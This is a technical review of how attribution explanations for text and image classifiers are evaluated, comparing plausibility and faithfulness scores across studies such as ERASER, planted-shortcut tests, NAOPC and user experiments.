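Zhou and colleagues gave beer reviews random labels, then changed every article to "the" in positive reviews and to "a" in negative ones. The classifier, an LSTM with an attention layer, was more than 97% accurate. Articles made up 7.9% of the words and received 8.6% of the attention, so a heat map would barely have shown that the classifier relied on them. The classifier may have got the information about the articles from the vectors at neighbouring words instead.

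In a harder version, only the articles in one half of each review predicted the label. When the predictive half was the second, the useful articles received 12.0% of the attention on average and the useless ones 12.6%. Models that select words before classifying did better. Almost all the words they selected were articles, but some of those articles were useless. So a selection can include words that made no difference to the prediction, even when the prediction depends only on the selected words.

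### Planted words in BERT and LSTM classifiers

Attribution methods can disagree completely about a natural example. For one film-review sentence, the gradient's L2 norm gave "eastwood" the highest score of any token, while LIME and input×gradient gave it the lowest. In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) planted made-up tokens as shortcuts in film reviews and Wikipedia comments to test which methods a developer could trust to reveal them.

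In the simplest case, a single planted token determined the label. In the others, a token determined the label only if a second one was also present, or the order of two tokens determined it. The researchers mixed examples containing these tokens with the original data, so the classifiers also had to learn the real task. On test texts where only the planted tokens predicted the label, these classifiers were almost 100% accurate, while classifiers trained only on the original data were 50% accurate.

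The table shows the share of planted tokens that each method ranked at the top, averaged over the nine published scores for each model. The integrated gradients results are for the baseline that scored best on each model.

| Method | BERT | LSTM |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient, L2 norm | 0.98 | 0.61 |
| LIME | 0.83 | 0.85 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.65 | 0.88 |
| Input×gradient | 0.44 | 0.82 |
| Gradient, mean | 0.42 | 0.35 |

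The gradient's L2 norm was nearly perfect on BERT but much weaker on the LSTM. For input×gradient, Bastings and colleagues summed the products, which ranks words in the same order as averaging them. Input×gradient's poor result on BERT is therefore consistent with the earlier finding that positive and negative entries cancel out.

Plausibility would have been a useful guide for BERT. Zaman and Belinkov's plausibility scores for the matching versions of the top four methods in this table have a rank correlation of 0.8 with these results, although their classifiers had a different task. Applying that ranking to another architecture is risky, since the best method on BERT came fourth on the LSTM. Simple tests can also mislead. On the LSTM, input×gradient found every single-token cue, but only 35% of the planted tokens in long film reviews when a token's meaning depended on a second one.

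### Training objectives tested against known shortcuts

Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, combined both kinds of intervention. They placed pictures of clothing on unrelated photographs and trained models to name the garment. A shortcut (a coloured patch in the corner, the type of background or a tint over the whole image) also indicated the correct class with probability 0.5, 0.8 or 0.95. The garment's outline $E$ served as the human rationale.

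The researchers added each of four objectives to the classification loss. Here $\xi$ is the normalized gradient map and $f(x)$ is the model's prediction.

| Objective | Loss | What it rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency | $\text{CE}(f(x_{\text{object}}), y)$ | Naming the garment with everything else hidden |
| Uncertainty | $\text{KL}(f(x_{\text{hidden}}), \text{uniform})$ | Giving no confident answer when the garment is hidden |
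| Invariance | $\lVert \xi\odot(1-E)\rVert_1$ | Keeping attribution off the background |
| Alignment | $1-\cos(\xi, E)$ | Making the attribution map resemble the outline |

Sufficiency and Uncertainty change the images the model sees, whereas Invariance and Alignment constrain the explanation. The direct measure of reliance was the model's accuracy on garment-only images minus its accuracy on shortcut-only images.

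The Sufficiency objective reduced reliance on shortcuts most clearly, while Uncertainty rarely helped. Sufficiency worked best for patches and strongly predictive backgrounds, which disappear when everything except the garment is hidden. Accuracy on images with random shortcuts rose by up to 4.8 percentage points on average. The objective worked less well for tints, because a tint also covers the garment.

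Invariance and Alignment had the largest effect on plausibility, raising the share of attribution inside the outline by up to 14 points on average, but they improved accuracy by at most 1.6 points. The plausibility gains were clear for plain gradients, SmoothGrad (which averages gradients over noisy copies of the image) and integrated gradients, but weaker for occlusion, LIME and SHAP. If the models had fully switched to relying on the garment, the attributions from all six methods should have moved towards it. This suggests that training partly reshaped the gradient map without a matching change in what the model used.

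The faithfulness test replaces pixels step by step, once from the highest-ranked down and once from the lowest-ranked up:

$$\text{score} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\,(L_i - M_i), \qquad w_i = \Bigl(1-\tfrac{i-1}{n}\Bigr)^{3}$$

$M_i$ is 1 if the model still makes its original prediction after step $i$ when the highest-ranked pixels are removed first. $L_i$ is defined the same way, but with the lowest-ranked pixels removed first. With a good ranking, the prediction changes early in the first case and stays the same in the second. The weight $w_i$ makes the early steps count most.

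Invariance and Alignment improved this score in some settings, mostly for gradient methods on ResNet18, a convolutional network. The Sufficiency objective often lowered it there. When backgrounds matched the class 95% of the time, Sufficiency made ResNet18 more accurate and less dependent on the shortcut, but the faithfulness scores of all six attribution methods fell.

The same thing happened when Dembinsky and colleagues combined all four objectives on images whose patch matched the class 95% of the time. ResNet18 relied less on the patch and its explanations became more plausible, but faithfulness dropped across the attribution methods. The researchers think the explanations shifted towards the garment more than the model's reliance did. An untrained reader might prefer the new explanations because of that shift. The original model's explanations had scored well on faithfulness because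 they pointed to the patch, which the model was using.

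## How much of the gap comes from the measurements

Plausibility and faithfulness scores both contain error, which can make two closely related properties look unrelated. Error can also consistently favour one kind of method and create a false reversal. It explains some of the conflicts in the earlier comparisons, but not all.

### How noise weakens a correlation

If two scores are noisy, the correlation between them tends to be closer to zero than the correlation between the properties they measure. Statisticians call this attenuation:

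$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}}\,\sqrt{R_P\,R_F}$$

$R_P$ and $R_F$ are the reliabilities of the plausibility and faithfulness scores, meaning the share of the variation in each score that isn't measurement error. If the true correlation is 0.8, $R_P$ is 0.7 and $R_F$ is 0.5, the expected observed correlation is 0.8 × √(0.7 × 0.5) = 0.47.

The formula assumes that the errors in the two scores are independent, and it holds only approximately for rank correlations. Under the formula, random error shrinks a correlation but doesn't change its sign. It can therefore explain a coefficient near zero, but a consistently negative one needs another cause, such as a bias in favour of certain methods.

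Reliability is lowest when the methods have similar scores. In Zaman and Belinkov's comparison, the average comprehensiveness scores of thirteen variants had a standard deviation of 0.01. If the error in those averages had a standard deviation of 0.008, their reliability would be 1 − 0.008²/0.01² = 0.36. Their measured correlation with an error-free plausibility score would then be 0.6, even if the true correlation were perfect. The same error would hardly matter for the translation scores, which had a standard deviation of 0.25.

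In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019) tested the reliability of faithfulness scores on an image classifier. They ranked the attribution methods separately for each image and measured the agreement between rankings with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 if every image gives the same ranking and 0 if the rankings agree only by chance. They found that the scores can be unreliable for individual images, and that different faithfulness scores did not measure the same property. A ranking averaged over thousands of inputs can still be stable, so low agreement between single inputs is a bigger problem for studies that correlate scores across inputs than for studies that compare methods by their average scores.

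### Inputs unlike the training data

Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, think a common objection to deletion tests needs a stronger argument. The objection is that researchers can't tell whether the output changed because the model lost information or because a text with missing words was unfamiliar. But for a particular trained model, replacing the words did change the output, so the cause isn't in doubt.

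Their own argument is that people expect an explanation to reflect what the model learned from data, but a model's output on unfamiliar inputs depends partly on its random starting weights and other training settings. Suppose researchers train BERT to classify the sentiment of single words, then test an explanation by replacing the word with a mask token. Every test input becomes the same lone mask token, which never appeared in the training data. The model's output for it is largely accidental, yet every faithfulness score depends on that output.

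Hase and colleagues address this by also training the model on incomplete texts. Each text appears twice in its training batch, once in full and once with only 5, 10, 20 or 50% of its tokens, chosen at random. This lowered accuracy by an average of 0.7 percentage points over six datasets. The table shows how it changed comprehensiveness for LIME and integrated gradients, in percentage points.

| Dataset | LIME, ordinary → retrained | Integrated gradients, ordinary → retrained | LIME's lead, ordinary → retrained |
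|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 82.18 → 75.34 | 34.01 → 43.22 | 48.17 → 32.12 |
| BoolQ | 52.02 → 36.25 | 16.80 → 12.20 | 35.22 → 24.05 |
| Evidence Inference | 47.60 → 33.97 | 26.51 → 20.87 | 21.09 → 13.10 |
| FEVER | 33.86 → 22.06 | 17.81 → 13.69 | 16.05 → 8.37 |
| MultiRC | 39.75 → 28.57 | 15.53 → 11.84 | 24.22 → 16.73 |

LIME stays ahead on every dataset, but its lead shrinks by a third to a half. It also leads on sufficiency, although on SNLI that lead falls from 23.76 points to 5.83. Unfamiliar inputs therefore exaggerated the difference between these two methods without changing their order. The comparison is less informative about gradient methods in general, because Hase and colleagues summed the entries of each word's integrated gradients, which lets positive and negative entries cancel.

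The results also depend on how words are removed. Hase and colleagues removed random words from inputs to normally trained BERT and RoBERTa models in five ways and measured the loss of accuracy. Accuracy fell least when they replaced the words with mask tokens or blocked the model's attention to them. Replacing embeddings with zeros lowered BERT's accuracy on film-review sentences by up to 10.45 points more than using mask tokens, and cutting words out of the text lowered RoBERTa's accuracy by up to 4.72 points more than blocking attention. Training the models on incomplete texts almost eliminated these differences.

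Developers could also exploit this weakness. In *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023) greatly raised a model's comprehensiveness and sufficiency scores without changing its predictions or explanations on ordinary test inputs. They relied on the difference between ordinary texts and the fragments that deletion tests create. Two models that behave identically in normal use can therefore have very different faithfulness scores.

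### Soft erasure

Zhao and Aletras (2023), in *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics*, tried to keep test inputs closer to normal text by erasing only part of each word. If $x_i$ is a word's embedding and $a_i$ its attribution score between 0 and 1, the altered embedding is

$$x_i' = x_i \odot e_i, \qquad e_i \sim \text{Bernoulli}(q), \qquad q = \begin{cases} a_i & \text{for sufficiency}\\ 1-a_i & \text{for comprehensiveness}\end{cases}$$

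Each entry of a word's embedding is kept with probability $q$ and otherwise set to zero. In the comprehensiveness test, about 77 of the 768 entries are kept for a word with a score of 0.9, and about 691 for a word with a score of 0.1. There is no cut-off for how many words to delete, and the result depends on the sizes of the attribution scores as well as their order.

Zhao and Aletras compared soft and ordinary erasure by counting how often a real attribution got a better faithfulness score than random numbers did on the same input. Across five methods and four datasets, soft erasure was a modest improvement over ordinary erasure. It raised the share from 0.394 to 0.529 for comprehensiveness and from 0.349 to 0.462 for sufficiency. Chance would give 0.5 if there were no ties, but both versions create ties by counting any rise in probability as zero, which may explain why most of these shares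 are below 0.5.

The two kinds of erasure rank the methods differently on comprehensiveness but similarly on sufficiency. Across the five methods, the rank correlation between the soft and ordinary scores, calculated here from the published averages, is −0.8 for comprehensiveness and +0.9 for sufficiency. DeepLift, a method similar to integrated gradients, beats random numbers most often under soft comprehensiveness but second least often under ordinary comprehensiveness. The soft comprehensiveness results are all between 0.514 and 0.561, so small differences decide that ranking.

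Soft-erasure results also depend on how each method scales its scores. By the formula, an attribution that gives every word a score of 1 erases everything in the comprehensiveness test and nothing in the sufficiency test. It therefore gets a perfect result on both without identifying any important words. Researchers can prevent this by rescaling every attribution to the same total, but the choice of scale would then affect the ranking.

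### AOPC scores and the range each model allows

AOPC averages the drop in probability over several deletion steps. Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues (2024), in *Normalized AOPC*, showed that the best possible score differs from model to model. They use a version that deletes words one at a time until none are left. In one of their examples, two linear models each return 1.0 for a text of four words. Model 1 gives the words weights of 0.2, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.4, and Model 2 gives them 0, 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2. Those weights are the true attributions, and deleting words in the right order gives

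$$\text{Model 1: } \frac{0.4+0.7+0.9+1.0}{4} = 0.75 \qquad \text{Model 2: } \frac{0.7+0.9+1.0+1.0}{4} = 0.90$$

Both attributions are perfect, but Model 1 gets the lower score because it relies on more words. To correct for this, Edin and colleagues rescale each score between the lowest and highest values that any order of deletion can produce for that model and input:

$$\text{NAOPC} = \frac{\text{AOPC} - \text{AOPC}_{\min}}{\text{AOPC}_{\max} - \text{AOPC}_{\min}}$$

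Both perfect attributions now score 1. Finding the exact limits for a twelve-word text means trying about 479 million orders, so the researchers use beam search for longer texts. Beam search builds the order word by word and keeps only the most promising partial orders.

On short restaurant and shop reviews, the upper limit averaged about 0.3 for one sentiment model and 0.8 for another, so a score of 0.25 is close to the maximum for the first and far below it for the second. Edin and colleagues compared the rankings before and after the correction using Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical. Across five datasets, the correlation for rankings of models ranged from 0.25 to 0.93 on comprehensiveness and from 0.43 to 1 on sufficiency. For rankings of attribution methods, it was at least 0.81.

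The correction has little effect on how methods compare because all methods explaining the same prediction have the same limits. It can't change their order on a single input, but it can shift their averages because it rescales each input's scores by a different amount.

Edin and colleagues counted eleven studies at leading conferences and journals that may need re-evaluation because they compare AOPC across models. In one of them, Resck and colleagues trained classifiers with human rationales and found that comprehensiveness changed by at most 0.10. Training could have shifted the limits of the score by that much without making the explanations any less faithful.

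Text length affects these scores as well. Suppose a single word determines the prediction and a method ranks it fifth. If the test deletes words one at a time until none are left, the average drop is 96% of the maximum in a text of 100 words but only 60% in a text of ten. The same mistake lowers the score much less in the long text, so the scores of good and mediocre methods are closer together there.

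### Three faithfulness criteria and three winners

Even without noise, different faithfulness criteria can rank the same explanations in opposite orders. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, proved this with a model that has four inputs, which can stand for four words. With all four words present, its output is 20. Removing one word lowers the output by 12, 3, 2 or 1, depending on the word. The output for some pairs of words is:

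| Words present | Output |
|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 1 |
| 3 and 4 | 6 |
| 2 and 3 | 7 |
| 1 and 4 | 5 |

Three attributions explain this output. Infidelity is the average squared difference between each word's score and the effect of removing that word. Sufficiency and comprehensiveness use the two top-ranked words.

| Scores for words 1 to 4 | Top two words | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
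|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | 1 and 2 | 0 | 20 − 1 = 19 | 20 − 6 = 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | 20 − 7 = 13 | 20 − 5 = 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 3 and 4 | 28 | 20 − 6 = 14 | 20 − 1 = 19 |

Each attribution is best on one criterion. The criteria conflict because the words interact. Removing word 1 from the full text has the largest effect, but words 1 and 2 produce almost no output without the other two. If annotators had marked words 2 and 3, the same attribution would be best on both plausibility and sufficiency, but not on the other two criteria.

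Shanklin and colleagues argue that criteria such as plausibility and faithfulness test different claims about the model, so the gap between their scores is not measurement error and would remain with more data.

In ERASER, the rankings by comprehensiveness and sufficiency have an average correlation of 0.64, much higher than plausibility's correlation with either. Among Zaman and Belinkov's thirteen variants, however, comprehensiveness and sufficiency have a correlation of only about 0.2, and each correlates more strongly with plausibility (0.72 for comprehensiveness and 0.42 for sufficiency).

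### Why LIME leads in some studies and trails in others

LIME has the best comprehensiveness of ERASER's three methods on six of the seven datasets, including e-SNLI. In Atanasova and colleagues' study, which also tests a BERT model on e-SNLI, LIME does clearly worse than the gradient methods that use the L2 norm. Because both results are on e-SNLI, differences in task or text length can't explain the conflict.

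One possible cause of the gap is circularity. LIME, occlusion and Shapley sampling remove words and record the change in output, and deletion tests measure faithfulness in much the same way. Zhou and Shah (2022), in *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics*, proved that no method can beat occlusion on two such tests. One checks whether deleting the top-ranked word changes the predicted label, and the other correlates each word's score with the effect of deleting that word alone.

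Zhou and Shah then used beam search to find the order of words that maximises comprehensiveness minus sufficiency. On film-review sentences, with RoBERTa as the classifier, the methods scored as follows:

| Method | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Beam search | 0.740 | 0.020 |
| LIME | 0.682 | 0.033 |
| SHAP | 0.612 | 0.034 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.525 | 0.044 |
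| Occlusion | 0.509 | 0.040 |
| Gradient, L2 norm | 0.327 | 0.108 |
| Random | 0.218 | 0.212 |

The gradient method here uses the L2 norm and still does worse than everything except random scores, so aggregation alone does not explain its poor performance. If ERASER had averaged its gradients, that could account for LIME's lead in that benchmark, but not for this result.

Circularity alone doesn't explain the conflict either, because it should have helped every method that removes words. In Atanasova and colleagues' results for BERT on e-SNLI, occlusion and Shapley sampling are at best barely better than a random ranking. A mismatch between the method and the test may be responsible. Their occlusion method replaced words with zeros, while their test replaced them with mask tokens, and Hase and colleagues found that models respond quite differently to the two. By contrast, Zhou and Shah deleted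 words both to compute occlusion scores and to test them, and Hase and colleagues used the same kind of removal for LIME and for the test.

The number of altered texts that LIME uses could also matter. Atanasova and colleagues report that for BERT on e-SNLI, LIME used about 0.4 times as much computation as occlusion, which needs about 28 runs of the model for an average input. If these measurements are comparable, LIME had only about eleven runs to estimate scores for 27 words. On tweets, it used 48 times as much computation as occlusion, or about 1,000 runs, and was 5 points behind the best method, compared with 11 on e-SNLI. According to the *Supplement to "The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods"*, Hase and colleagues gave LIME 996 runs per explanation.

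Random variation also accounts for some of the difference. Over five training runs of BERT on e-SNLI, LIME's masking score had a standard deviation of 10.8, compared with about 2 for the L2 gradient methods. But with the CNN, LIME's standard deviation was only 1.67, and its score was still no better than random.

The two studies also measure different outcomes. LIME estimates each word's effect on a class probability, which is what comprehensiveness measures, whereas Atanasova and colleagues tracked the F1 score. They also masked tokens in coarse steps of 10%, while ERASER's smallest step is 1%. With BERT's limit of 512 tokens, the first 10% step on a long film review masks about 51, so ranking the decisive word first instead of fiftieth doesn't improve a method's score.

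A combination of these causes fits the evidence best. LIME does well when it has many runs and when the test removes words the same way and measures the same output as LIME. That match probably explains part of its lead in ERASER. Its explanations could still be right, because Zhou and Shah's beam search, which optimises the deletion scores directly, also did well in tests where the important words were known. In Bastings and colleagues' tests with planted words, which involve no deletion, the L2 gradient beat LIME on BERT but lost to it on an LSTM. A direct comparison would give LIME a fixed number of runs and test both methods on the same e-SNLI classifier, with deletion and with mask tokens.

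### Errors in the human marks

Annotators disagree about which words justify a label. ERASER's kappa values for annotator agreement range from 0.62 to 0.85, and some are probably too high. For BoolQ, Movie Reviews and e-SNLI, DeYoung and colleagues compared each annotator with a majority vote that included that annotator's own marks. The highest value, for FEVER, comes from only 24 documents.

Random disagreement between annotators lowers every method's plausibility score, but it has less effect on the order of the methods, because all of them are scored against the same marks and the errors partly average out over many texts. A habit that annotators share, such as marking whole sentences, does not average out. In ERASER, plausibility and comprehensiveness correlate positively only on FEVER and e-SNLI, the two datasets with the highest annotator agreement (kappa). The correlations are negative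 on the other four datasets with a kappa value. If random disagreement were the only cause, those four correlations should be nearer zero. The pattern could also be a coincidence. If kappa were unrelated to the sign of the correlation, the two positive datasets would be the two with the highest kappa one time in fifteen.

Annotators who stopped once they had justified the label left much of the evidence unmarked. They marked 7.45% of the text in one set of ERASER's film reviews, but when DeYoung and colleagues asked for all the evidence in another set, annotators marked 19.1%. If the reviews are comparable, a method that ranked all the evidence above the rest of the text, with the evidence itself in random order, would have an average precision of only about 7.45/19.1 = 0.39 against the incomplete marks. A method that found only the obvious passages could score higher on plausibility but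 lower on comprehensiveness.

However, incomplete marks don't explain ERASER's reversal on Movie Reviews. DeYoung and colleagues hired two people to mark all the evidence in each of the 200 test reviews. The published scores appear to use these fuller marks, because a random ranking has an AUPRC of 0.259, far above what marks covering 7% of the text would give.

Wrong predictions can also widen the gap, because annotators mark reasons for the correct label while ERASER's deletion tests use the label the model predicted. Suppose a negative review reads "superb cast, dull plot" and annotators marked "dull", but the model predicts positive because of "superb". An attribution that ranks "superb" first is faithful to the prediction but scores lower on plausibility because annotators didn't mark that word.

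This mismatch could affect some methods more than others. LIME and gradients explain a particular class, but attention weights are the same for every class, so attention may lose less plausibility than the other two when predictions are often wrong. This could partly explain LIME's below-random AUPRC on CoS-E, where 51% of predictions are wrong, but not the reversal on Movie Reviews, where the model's F1 score is 0.970.

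To measure plausibility, Atanasova and colleagues explain the correct label. This removes the mismatch with the human marks, but when the model is wrong, the explained label differs from the prediction. Using only correctly classified inputs avoids both mismatches but leaves out the errors that developers often most want to understand.

### Reversals that could be artefacts

Differences between models are the least reliable evidence that plausibility and faithfulness conflict. Atanasova and colleagues base their conclusion that the two scores are separate on such a comparison, but their masking score, like AOPC, depends on the model as well as the attributions. Their comparison therefore can't show that the more plausible explanations are less faithful.

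ERASER's reversals are harder to dismiss because they occur within one model. Poor predictions and scores near the random level could explain the reversals on CoS-E, BoolQ and Evidence Inference, but not the one on Movie Reviews. Unfamiliar inputs and LIME's similarity to the faithfulness test may still have made that one larger.

Leaving out LIME removes the circularity problem, since neither attention nor gradients work by deleting words. Attention then scores higher than gradients on plausibility but lower on comprehensiveness on six of the seven datasets. When faithfulness is measured by sufficiency instead, the same method does better on both plausibility and faithfulness on six of the seven. Circularity therefore doesn't explain the conflict between attention and gradients on comprehensiveness, but that conflict doesn't extend to faithfulness in general.

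Sato and colleagues found a stronger result on exam answers. When attention was trained to match the graders' marks, the least plausible method was the most faithful on all three of their faithfulness measures, so disagreement among those measures can't explain the reversal.

Delaunay's reversal for leave-one-out also holds up under both deletion and masking, though the method's lead in plausibility was small.

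The most secure evidence comes from Zhou, Booth and colleagues' experiment with beer reviews, in which attention barely singled out the grammatical articles that the classifier relied on. This result does not depend on deletion, so no correction to comprehensiveness or sufficiency would change it.

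## Choosing an attribution method when the scores disagree

Some conflicts between plausibility and faithfulness remain after correcting for measurement problems, so a developer may still have to choose between a method whose explanations look right and one that does better on faithfulness tests. Many choose the more plausible method. *Why is plausibility surprisingly problematic as an XAI criterion?* (Jin et al., 2023) cites a review of 181 papers that introduced an explanation method and tested it quantitatively. Plausibility was the most common of twelve criteria, used in 68 papers. The paper also cites a study in which 32% of 25 machine-learning practitioners chose a method for its plausibility.

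### A highlighter that ignores the model

Suppose a developer trains a program to predict which words people will mark, using only texts and human rationales, with no access to the classifier. Given "Spielberg directs a moving story", it highlights "moving" and gets a perfect plausibility score, an average precision of 1. It would highlight the same word if the classifier relied on "Spielberg" or had random weights, so its output contains no information about the classifier.

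Such programs are easy to build. Chan and colleagues' plausibility-only extractor was close to one. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a text generator trained on human-written explanations, so its output is convincing but not necessarily faithful. Wang and Wang (2022) point out in *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* that a simple edge detector would score well on plausibility for images, because the edges in a photograph usually belong to the object.

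Wang and Wang also built the opposite case, a faithful explanation with no plausibility. They used a linear classifier of handwritten digits, which multiplies each pixel by a weight and adds up the results, so the products are the pixels' true contributions to the score. Their plausibility test checked whether the pixel with the largest contribution lay inside a box around the digit. They then changed the weight of the top-left corner pixel by the same amount for all ten digits. This raised every digit's score equally, so the predictions and the 79.51% accuracy did not change. But the corner pixel now made the largest contribution, so the plausibility score fell from 100% to 0%.

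This second example is less decisive than it looks. The corner pixel adds equally to the scores for "7" and "1", so an explanation of why the classifier output one digit rather than the other could reasonably leave it out.

The blind highlighter has no access to the model, so it doesn't prove that plausibility is useless for comparing methods that do, such as LIME and integrated gradients.

### Jin and colleagues' case against plausibility

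Jin and colleagues argue that plausibility is a poor criterion even if all the candidate methods are reasonably faithful. They mainly worry about "misleading explanations," which are plausible explanations of wrong predictions. People tend to accept a conclusion when the reasons for it sound good. If a developer makes all explanations more convincing, users will accept more of the model's mistakes, and those who later notice the mistakes may stop trusting the system altogether.

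They prove a related result about people and models working together. Let $A$ be the model's accuracy and $H$ the user's accuracy when working alone. The user accepts a share $a_1$ of the model's correct answers and a share $a_0$ of its wrong ones, and otherwise decides alone. If the user's errors are unrelated to the model's, the accuracy of the two together is

$$T = A\,a_1 + H\,\bigl[A(1-a_1) + (1-A)(1-a_0)\bigr]$$

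When $a_1$ and $a_0$ are both equal to $a$, this reduces to $aA + (1-a)H$, a weighted average that can't exceed the better of the two accuracies. For example, suppose a model is right 80% of the time and a user is right 70% of the time. If the user accepts 90% of answers, whether right or wrong, their joint accuracy is 79%. More convincing explanations could raise it to at most 80%, when the user accepts every answer. But if the user accepts 95% of the correct answers and only 50% of the wrong ones, joint accuracy is about 86%.

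The evidence that plausible explanations increase acceptance comes partly from a study by Jin and colleagues, in which 35 neurosurgeons each graded brain tumours on 25 MRI scans. The doctors made a first judgement, saw the model's answer with a heat map, and then made a final decision. They also rated from 0 to 10 how well the highlighted area matched their clinical judgement. The average rating was 6.45 for the 649 final decisions that agreed with the model and 3.82 for the 95 that disagreed. However, a doctor who already agreed with the model may have rated its heat map more generously for that reason. The study adjusted for how easy each scan was, but not for the doctor's first judgement.

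Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) tested the effect of explanations more directly in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, using a model about as accurate as the participants. Explanations made people more likely to accept the model's recommendations, whether right or wrong, and didn't improve joint accuracy. The study compared having an explanation with having none, so it doesn't show how much plausibility contributed.

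Jin and colleagues also compared 16 attribution methods on brain scans and found that the more plausible methods produced more misleading explanations. This is partly a result of how they defined a misleading explanation, as one whose plausibility score exceeds the probability of the correct label by a set margin. Methods with higher plausibility scores will therefore tend to produce more of them.

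They propose that an explanation should look plausible when the model's prediction is correct and implausible when it is wrong, so that users know when to overrule the model. Current methods do this poorly. In earlier tests on brain scans, they found a correlation of only about 0.3 to 0.4 between plausibility and the probability of the correct label.

This proposal works only if faithfulness remains a separate requirement, as Jin and colleagues intend. Jacovi and Goldberg's imaginary system, whose highlights only signal whether the model is right, would meet the new criterion very well without being faithful.

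### Replies in favour of plausibility

Plausibility and faithfulness scores correlated positively in several benchmarks, so a developer who knows only that one method is more plausible has some reason to expect it to be more faithful. The scores can correlate across the different explanations a developer compares when choosing a method even if, as Jin and colleagues object, they are independent once the explanation is fixed.

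Measuring plausibility as a stand-in for faithfulness usually takes more work than measuring faithfulness itself. Plausibility requires people to annotate texts, whereas the ERASER versions of comprehensiveness and sufficiency need only about eleven runs of the model per input and no annotation.

Another reply is that an explanation has to make sense to its reader. *Towards a Unified Framework for Evaluating Explanations* (2024) holds that an explanation must be plausible before readers can understand it, and that they must understand it before they can find it useful. *Understanding User Preferences in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) calls plausibility necessary for every purpose of explanation. According to *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of evaluation criteria, most researchers' lists of criteria include plausibility because it helps people accept and interpret explanations.

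Readers need to understand an explanation, but they don't need to agree with it. In the newsgroup example, the highlighted words "Posting" and "Host" were useful because they made no sense as reasons. Jin and colleagues give the example of an image classifier that recognises a bee by the flower it sits on. A heat map over the flower may puzzle people. A caption that names the flower as the reason makes the explanation clear, and although the explanation is still implausible, it reveals a fault in the model.

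An implausible explanation can also result from a faulty attribution method. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (Nauta et al., 2022) warns that inspecting the explanation is not enough to tell whether the model or the method is at fault. A faithfulness test can help determine which it is.

### User experiments on faithfulness

Choosing the most faithful method doesn't guarantee a useful explanation either. In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) recruited 1,150 online workers and tested whether heat maps helped them learn how a classifier behaves. *Sparks of Explainability*, Fel's (2024) doctoral thesis on image classifiers, also reports these experiments.

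In each of three rounds, each participant saw five images with the classifier's predictions and, in most groups, heat maps from one attribution method. They then guessed what the classifier would predict for seven new images, without heat maps. The usefulness score is a group's accuracy divided by the accuracy of a group that never saw heat maps, combined over the three rounds.

In the first of three tasks, the classifier told huskies from wolves by the background, such as snow or grass. In the second, it sorted leaves from two plant families that untrained people can't easily tell apart. In the third, it confused kit foxes with red foxes, and half of the examples were mistakes.

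| Heat map | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 1.34 | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| Occlusion | 1.22 | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20 | 1.13 | 0.93 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.15 | 1.11 | 0.98 |
| Saliency | 1.06 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| Input×gradient | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Visually striking areas, no model | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |

Grad-CAM, a method that highlights broad regions, helped most with the huskies. In the last round, participants who had seen its maps predicted the classifier's answers 84.1% of the time, compared with 62.9% for those who had seen none. Only SmoothGrad was significantly better than no heat map on both the husky and leaf tasks. No method helped with the foxes. The last row of the table shows the results for a blind highlighter, which marks eye-catching parts of an image without using the classifier. It gave no clear benefit on any task.

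Colin and colleagues then compared usefulness with faithfulness, which they measured by deleting the highest-ranked pixels. They found a weak and possibly negative relation. On the husky and leaf tasks, the least useful methods were among the most faithful.

The deletion test may be partly responsible for this. When Wang and Wang applied a similar test to another image classifier, masking random pixels damaged its performance faster than masking the pixels Grad-CAM ranked highest. By that measure, Grad-CAM is less faithful than a random ranking, yet it was the most useful method on the husky task. Scattered missing pixels probably disrupt an image more than one missing patch does. The experiments therefore show only that this faithfulness score is a poor guide to usefulness, and faithfulness itself may still matter.

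The experiments don't support choosing by plausibility either, because Colin and colleagues did not compare the methods' usefulness with their plausibility scores. In the husky task, a plausible heat map would have highlighted the animal and hidden the classifier's reliance on the background.

For the foxes, Colin and colleagues suspect a limit of heat maps in general. A map can show that the classifier used the ears, but not whether it used their shape, size or colour. Across the tasks, heat maps were less useful when the highlighted regions of the two classes looked alike. Text may have less of this problem because a highlight picks out a specific word, but it still doesn't show how the model combined that word with others.

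### The cost of choosing the most plausible method

The figures below, calculated from DeYoung and colleagues' published ERASER scores, show how much faithfulness a developer would lose by always choosing the method with the highest AUPRC. The fifth column gives the most plausible method's lead in faithfulness over a random ranking, as a share of the most faithful method's lead. Conversely, the last column gives the AUPRC lost by choosing the method with the best comprehensiveness.

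| Dataset | Most plausible | Best comprehensiveness | Comprehensiveness lost | Share of lead over random kept | AUPRC lost by the opposite choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence Inference | Attention | Gradients | 0.048 | None | 0.490 |
| BoolQ | Attention | LIME | 0.018 | 36% | 0.452 |
| Movie Reviews | Attention | LIME | 0.058 | 55% | 0.137 |
| FEVER | LIME | LIME | 0 | 100% | 0 |
| MultiRC | Attention | LIME | 0.177 | 4% | 0.036 |
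| CoS-E | Attention | LIME | 0.143 | 5% | 0.062 |
| e-SNLI | LIME | LIME | 0 | 100% | 0 |

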